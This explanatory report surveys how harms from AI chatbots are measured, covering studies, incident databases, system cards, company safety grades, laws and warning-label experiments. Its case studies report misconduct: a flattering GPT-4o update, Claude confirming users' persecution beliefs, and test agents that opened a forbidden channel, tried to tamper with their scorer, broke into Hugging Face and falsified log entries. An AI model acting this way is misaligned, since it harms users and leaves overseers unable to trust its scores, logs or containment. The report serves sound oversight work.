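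OpenAI also measured whether ChatGPT's replies had improved, and the size of the improvement depended on the method. In its automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. It estimated a 65% reduction in real use. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the model OpenAI used in the other two comparisons. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the three subjects. The estimate from real use is the most relevant to users, although it depends on the same kind of automated detection as the shares in the table.

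### Anthropic's study of users' judgment

A user can be worse off after a conversation without being in crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that might weaken people's own judgment. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to avoid one of these. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered.

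A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, and severe potential to distort the user's actions if the user hands over many personal decisions to Claude.

The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
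2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to Claude.
3. The larger model wrote a structured summary of the behaviour it had found.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without quoting anyone word for word.

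Of the three kinds of severe potential harm, reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In one group of conversations, users believed they were being watched or persecuted, and Claude told them they were right, with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent them unchanged.

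The study also found signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had done something that seemed to go against their values. Some regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures minimums, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

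The 95% interval for the 0.048% figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it also missed a tenth of the cases this figure is meant to count, the corrected figure would be about 0.053%, which is outside the interval. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. If there were five moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated a tenth of the moderate ones severe, the severe count would be 50% too high.

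The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. The potential for distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved the same way but had fewer programmers among its users would have a higher overall rate. Readers also can't use the two companies' figures to tell which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations.

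Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase might reflect new models, more vulnerable people giving ratings, or people becoming more willing to confide in Claude, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

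Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They also approved more often than average of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. They approved much less often of conversations in which they had acted against their own values.

### Who else can see the conversations

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot. An outside researcher usually can't, because the developer holds the conversations. A deployer may have records of its own application, and the pharmacy would learn more from such records than from Anthropic's averages.

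Outsiders can also work with a developer, as the MIT researchers did in their trial with OpenAI, or use conversations that people have agreed to share. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The people who took part got free access in return for being recorded, and people who know they are being recorded may confide less.

Researchers can also ask users directly. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries of how they used language models over four weeks of seeking healthcare, then interviewed them. The patients used the models to prepare for conversations with doctors, to understand medical terms, and for company. A diary can record what a patient did after closing the chatbot, which a developer's logs rarely show. But 25 patients are too few to estimate how common any of these uses is.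 The researchers had also told the patients that these tools don't replace professional care, which may have made them more careful.

### The Gallup survey of young people

Surveys can reach many more people, whichever chatbot they use. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) describes an online survey that the polling company Gallup conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault reports a sample of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a Russian report on the same survey, Antipov (2026) gives the sample as 15,925 and writes that the fieldwork took place between 28 May and 21 August 2026. Gallup's web page about the survey, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names Pinterest, a social media company, in its title.

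Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

Gallup's 33% and OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment don't conflict, because they measure different things. Gallup asked young people whether they had used any AI as a companion, which may be harmless. OpenAI looked at ChatGPT users of all kinds and counted only those who showed possible signs of an unhealthy attachment in a given week.

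The link between using AI companions and loneliness doesn't show that the companions caused the loneliness. Lonely people may have turned to AI, as may also be true of the heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, or something else might cause both.

An invented example shows how a shared cause could produce the link. Out of 1,000 young people, 200 have no adult they trust outside the family. Of these, 100 are lonely and 120 use an AI companion. Of the other 800, 160 are lonely and 210 use an AI companion. In this example, the companions have no effect on loneliness, and within each group users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. The 330 users then include 102 lonely people (60 from the first group and 42 from the second), or 31%. The 670 non-users include 158 (40 and 118), or 24%. The users are lonelier only because a larger share of them have no trusted adult outside the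 family.

Researchers can adjust only for things they have measured, such as trusted adults. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine from their findings whether loneliness leads young people to use AI or using AI makes them lonely.

Following the same people over time can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that tracked chatbot use, loneliness and major life events among more than 2,000 people for 12 months, and concludes that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people less lonely. That is better evidence than a single survey, but an unrecorded change in someone's life could still affect both their chatbot use and their loneliness. Another study, covered by the local news outlet KRDO, found that loneliness barely predicted whether young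 people became dependent on AI, and that feeling like a burden to others predicted it better.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness among ChatGPT users. Most of those users used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result doesn't settle how AI friends affect teenagers.

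### Incident databases

All of these studies count things that researchers decided in advance to look for. Incident reports start from an event that someone noticed, so they can reveal harms that nobody had planned to look for.

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, and anyone can submit a news article or other report to it. Editors check each submission and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one, so 50 articles about one event should count as one incident. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, it recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

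The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans international news, uses language models to pick out relevant articles, and groups those about the same event. It also separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have followed. The automated search finds far more cases than the editors of the AI Incident Database do, but this doesn't mean that more harm occurred. The two collections use different definitions and group articles differently, so adding their totals or treating the gap between them as a trend would be misleading.

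Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose wrong doses recommended by chatbots injure 1,000 people in one year, and newspapers report one case in 100. A database then gains ten incidents. The next year 800 people are injured, but a famous lawsuit has made reporters interested, and they cover one case in 25. The database gains 32 incidents, more than three times as many as the year before, even though injuries fell by a fifth.

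Lawsuits can cause a burst of reported incidents. OpenAI reported that a California court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file several more. If journalists cover those cases, incident databases may gain a cluster of entries at about the same time, even though the events took place over months or years. Newspapers will probably never report less noticeable harms, such as a parent giving slightly too little medicine for a week, or many of the harms in countries where few reporters cover AI.

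The rise from 233 to 362 incidents could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more news coverage or more work by the editors. Calculating a rate of harm would require knowing how many people used the systems and what share of harmful events were reported, and that share is almost never available.

One well-documented case still proves that a certain harm can happen, a possibility that even a thousand clean test results can't rule out. If investigators can examine the records, the case may also show how the harm happened and which safeguard failed. Two cases with unusually detailed accounts illustrate this.

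### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything. They posted screenshots in which it admired absurd business plans and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

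OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May. Before release, the update had gone through standard tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The standard tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report flattery.

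OpenAI had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, but none of its release tests measured it. A few people were uneasy about the update, but the test results were favourable and the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer flattering chatbots, so the update may have done well in the trial with users because it flattered them. The same preference may have affected the training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Sharma and colleagues cite research from 2023 that had already shown that training on human feedback can encourage flattery.

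This case shows that a model can pass a large developer's tests and still have a serious fault that ordinary users notice within days. OpenAI's explanation of the fault is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment, and no outsider could examine the training. The case doesn't show how often the model flattered people or how many it harmed. People post the most striking replies, so the screenshots are no guide to the average conversation. Someone who stopped taking medicine after using the model might not have mentioned it online, or might have stopped anyway.

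OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, give more weight to hands-on checks and add tests for flattery. These changes would catch the same fault if it came back. More generally, a vague complaint from an experienced tester deserves a follow-up before release, even when all the scores are good. If the pharmacist says that the new chatbot "sounds too sure of itself", the pharmacy could spend a day finding out why.

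### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second case, in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside account of what the agents did, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each had to exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used in the way the benchmark required.

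On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they believed that the automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the cheat would have worked.

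Because of this mistaken belief, the agents spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the scorer. One agent acted as coordinator and assigned work to many others. Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July as a branch of this project, and about 700 agents took part. It wound down on 12 July, when many of their runs ended.

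The Decoder, reporting on OpenAI's first account, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR found instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, lists finding solutions among their other reasons. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack, but checking for impossible tasks might have. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, so a clearer description of the task might not have stopped them.

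The investigators examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 7% of the records contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, anyone who plans to monitor agents by reading their logs needs to keep those logs where the agents can't change them.

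Two investigators from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. There was too much material for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its wording.

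The investigation left out several questions that the public might care about most. Greenblatt lists how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended and how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. The investigation also excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to share, unlike an air accident investigator, who can demand evidence.

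The case proves that agents can find one another, divide up work and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. A test that ran one agent at a time could not have revealed this. But this is only one event, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack, but all 1,200 had already found a forbidden channel. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents took part. Even that percentage isn't the chance that a single agent would misbehave, because the agents recruited one another. There might have been no attackers without the first message, or thousands if the agents had had a few more days.

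METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in an earlier report. According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Such a log wouldn't depend on journalists. If companies also recorded how many agents they had run, for how long and with what access, investigators could start to calculate how often agents break the rules.

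## What developers publish, and what reviews of it find

Until companies keep such a log, outsiders depend mainly on system cards, in which developers choose which tests to report.

### OpenAI's card of October 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers updated versions of two models. After a section on data and training, it turns to several kinds of test:

- how the models reply to requests that OpenAI restricts, with separate tests for images and for users under 18;
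- how well they resist jailbreaks and prompt injection;
- how they handle questions about health, including conversations with simulated users in distress;
- how often they make factual errors, including in cases that earlier users had flagged;
- whether they obey restrictions, respect warnings and deal honestly with users, for example when a search tool is broken.

HealthBench, one of the health tests OpenAI runs on its models, produces scores that need explanation. It checks replies against lists of criteria, so longer replies have more chances to earn points. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August card for two models, OpenAI corrects for this by treating 2,000 characters as the standard length. It adds 2.99 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters below that and subtracts the same for every 500 above.

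After this correction for length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0, 3.6 points more than GPT-5.5 Instant. Before it, the scores were 52.1 and 50.9, a gap of 1.2 points, so two-thirds of the corrected gain came from writing shorter replies. The correction is reasonable because padding doesn't help a worried parent. But a pharmacist who saw only "55.0" might well misread it as the percentage of answers that were safe.

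OpenAI also warns repeatedly that its error rates don't reflect ordinary use, because it built many of these tests from cases its models had handled badly. It says readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards, since the tests and graders change. The August card is therefore best for comparing the models tested side by side in it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions. But it did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in conversations with simulated users. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

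The plain-language summaries that OpenAI now writes for its largest models are more useful to non-specialists. The *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says the model has reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, opens with a change log and a similar overview.

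Even a careful reader can read the wrong card. In August, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol shared a name, a new one in ChatGPT and the July one in OpenAI's coding and work products. OpenAI added another update 22 days after publishing its October card for GPT-6 Luna, according to the list of cards on its *Deployment safety* page. A pharmacy should record exactly which version it rents and check for a new card whenever the version changes.

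Cards also contain little information about finished products. On 8 October, the day after OpenAI published the GPT-6 Sol card, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the campaign group Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas. In August, OpenAI had reported "strong performance" on its own tests for users under 18, but it was scoring a model against its own rules for teenagers, while Common Sense Media judged a product. The product has extra safeguards, which ought to make it safer than the model alone, so the two organisations may disagree about what counts as a failure.

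Developers don't follow a common format either. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's first card, the blogger thezvi calls the card a light read and complains that it lacks much of what Anthropic's cards contain.

### Energy, bias and the people who label data

The August card goes from notes on training data to an assessment of severe risks, with no section in between on how the model treats different social groups, how much energy it uses, or how the people who labelled its training data were treated. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how common such omissions are by examining 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources without the developer's involvement.

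The team checked each report for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention ("We check for bias"), 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

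Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64, but that gap probably overstates the difference in diligence. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject. The outside average could hardly be so high if a paper about bias also got a zero for omitting energy, whereas developers did get zeros for subjects they omitted. The comparison shows that outsiders who study a subject describe their work in detail, and that developers often leave the subject out.

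The omissions are better evidence. Only 8% of the release reports gave any information about the people who label data or moderate content. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the same quarter of 2025. The first figure comes from four models and the second from eleven, and the mix of companies changed in between, but the team also found declines within single companies. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest one. The industry-wide trend for bias is less clear, because the average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied.

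Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias, but they can't work out its energy use without knowing how much computing the developer bought and where. Even developers may not know all of this. One interviewee complained that some computing suppliers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center".

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with staff of commercial and nonprofit developers. An interviewee from a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another interviewee thought that companies kept quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention, partly because a toxic reply can damage a company's reputation.

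Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, and some gaps exist instead because researchers still lack reliable methods for measuring privacy risks or working conditions. But reporting energy use requires no new method, and developers used to do it, so the decline in that reporting looks like a choice.

Reuel and colleagues scored how much each report disclosed, not the quality of the tests, so a detailed account of a poor test could get a 3. Some co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample, though the team scored these by the same procedure as the rest.

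### Grades for whole companies

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use. In its third edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Greater secrecy explains only part of the drop, because the researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well even if the test results it disclosed were terrible.

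The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts assigned grades by domain, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits.

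Very few of the 37 indicators concern any product. Four are scores on sets of safety benchmarks, which at least test models. The others include whistleblower protection, military use of AI, safety research, and the company's position on regulation. These are reasonable things to assess in a company that may build much more powerful systems, but none of the indicators shows whether a pharmacy's chatbot asks about the strength of the syrup. A careful pharmacy using a model from Mistral, which came last, could build a safer chatbot than a careless pharmacy using one from Anthropic.

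A third review covers only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The team works at SaferAI, which had already published ratings of this kind.

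How a company ranks depends heavily on the questions reviewers ask, so anyone comparing companies on safety has to decide first which harms they mean. Cohere averaged 1.0 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used for social impacts, about twice Anthropic's 0.51. Cohere publishes more than Anthropic about bias and unequal performance but far less about catastrophic risks.

### Objections to the grades

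One complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index is that it rewards companies for agreeing with the institute. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute can reply that these are only two of 37 indicators, and that it publishes the evidence behind every grade so readers can weigh it differently.

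The choice of domains matters more. One of the six is "existential safety", meaning plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in it, a D+. If the six domains count equally, which fits the published figures, removing this one would raise Anthropic's overall grade from C+ to B−. The finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on including this domain. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it, but included it because it believes planning for such systems has become urgent. Readers who agree can use the C+, while those who care mostly about present harms can look at the grades for the present-harms domain, where Anthropic got a B− and OpenAI a C.

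The letter grades also look more precise than seven people's opinions can be. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.30. If every expert graded every domain and all 42 grades counted equally, raising one grade by one step, such as from C to C+, would add about 0.007 to the score. Three or four such changes would have kept OpenAI at C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. It has also added two indicators since the previous edition, on military use and on major incidents, which may have lowered some of the grades.

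A more basic objection is that these reviews mostly assess documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Reuel and colleagues worry that exposing gaps could encourage superficial compliance. The best answer is that written commitments give outsiders something to hold a company to, and regular reviews let them see when a company weakens one, as several did this year.

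Nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young industry. But they calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Reaching that score would not require inventing anything, although practices that suit one company may not suit all. The gap is widest in governance, where the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

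### What the law requires

Developers published all these documents voluntarily at first. Three sets of rules now make some of them compulsory, or close to it:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
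| Applies to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers of the most advanced models | Developers of general-purpose models; safety duties only for models with "systemic risk" |
| For the public | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety protocols | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
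| For officials | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| May be withheld | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Material on similar grounds | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |

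A developer that redacts part of a document under SB 53 must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, so readers can at least tell that something is missing. The EU code relies more on officials. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, gets the full reports, while the public gets summaries at most. The code also helps firms that build on a model, a group the American laws mostly overlook. A pharmacy in Europe that builds on a model should receive documentation of the model's abilities and limits if its developer has signed the code.

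None of these rules would make a developer tell the public how often its model recommends the wrong dose. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of model behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Wrong doses given to a thousand families in separate conversations would not qualify, however many children fell ill. The EU code comes closer by requiring signatories to report to the AI Office if they learn that a model with systemic risk has caused a death or serious harm to someone's health, but they don't have to publish the report.

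California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little. Most of the frameworks in their review already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and a promise only to consider something is hard to break. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for a framework, as the EU code partly does.

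### Evaluators inside the companies

Readers can't tell from publishing rules whether a developer's account is accurate, so some cards include results from outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. But the developer still publishes the card, and outsiders who test a model briefly before release see only what the developer shows them.

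In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as its employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

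OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish without the company's approval is an improvement, because a developer can no longer suppress a bad result. But the agreed scope matters as much, as the limits on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in showed. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas these companies invited their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement.

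These evaluators are also unlikely to fill the gaps in what developers report about social impact. Reuel and colleagues excluded earlier joint reports by developers and groups such as METR and Apollo Research from their dataset because the reports covered subjects, such as biological weapons, that fell outside all seven of their categories. An examiner with an employee's access could probably find out how much electricity a model used or what its data labellers earned, but only if the agreed scope included those questions.

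## Experiments on warnings, labels and numbers

Few parents will ever open a system card. Most people who use a chatbot see only a line under the chat box, such as "AI can make mistakes". A pharmacy that has tested its chatbot has more to tell them, but it first has to decide what it wants to achieve. It could have four aims:

- parents know what can go wrong;
- they trust the chatbot to the right degree, no more and no less than its answers deserve;
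- they make better decisions, such as checking a dose against the bottle;
- fewer children come to harm.

These aims can conflict. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 out of 100 parents who use the chatbot measure the right dose, compared with 72 out of 100 who have only the label. If a warning scares 100 parents away from the chatbot, their trust falls and about eight more of them measure the wrong dose. A warning that persuades them to keep using the chatbot but also check the bottle might prevent some wrong doses. A researcher who measured only trust could count the first warning as a success.

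### Fuller warnings about health advice

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether structured information about risks does more than the usual disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards, each with a short explanation of a risk, a sample health conversation and a note on what was wrong with the chatbot's reply.

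Two of these four groups got risks from a general list for language models, and the other two got risks from a list written for public health. In each pair, one group also got cards on why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text by probability. Everyone then read the same five conversations, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and filled in a questionnaire.

Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.4 points (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.6). Trust varied a lot within each group, so a random person shown the cards would trust chatbots less than a random person shown the disclaimer only about 62% of the time. Health-specific risks lowered trust more than general ones, although both sets of cards used health conversations as examples. Explaining why the risks arise seemed to lower trust a little further,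 but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written comments suggest why. Many people concluded that they should verify important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. Some also read too much into the examples. One participant took a card about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

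The results also depended on how much people knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two quiz questions. In the disclaimer group, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards narrowed both gaps, because trust fell most among people who knew little and only those who knew more became more confident about when to rely on AI. People who dislike effortful thinking became less confident.

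Zhou and colleagues tested at least ten combinations of personal trait and outcome for such differences, so some of those they found may be due to chance. The link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the links between knowledge and trust (p = 0.033) and between dislike of effortful thinking and confidence (p = 0.019) would not.

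Zhou and colleagues describe the fall in trust as a correction, because it brought people who knew little closer to people who knew more. That's plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much trust the chatbot deserved, and the better-informed participants may have been too trusting or too suspicious themselves. Confidence is also a poor measure of how well people decide, since someone who has been relying on a chatbot too readily ought to become less sure. Because the comparison group saw the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes", the experiment can't show whether that disclaimer has any effect.

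The cards made people less comfortable using a chatbot, rather than a web search, for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot to a search whether or not they saw the cards. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely may not care much that it gets facts wrong.

### Warnings about flattery

Flattery is a harder subject for a warning, because the user has no outside fact to check. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable, as in the earlier experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues. They randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the chat window:

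- no banner;
- a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Ibrahim and colleagues say recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI have focused on this kind of notice.

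The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The warnings did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The contrast is a little less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The longest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The 95% interval for the belief in being right extends to a reduction of 0.20, so a small but useful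 effect remains possible. The evidence against the longest warning is firmer for making amends, where the interval extends only to an improvement of 0.09.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations. Neither warning changed how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings rather than through any judgment about the chatbot's accuracy. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Some participants in the health experiment worried about other users but not about themselves.

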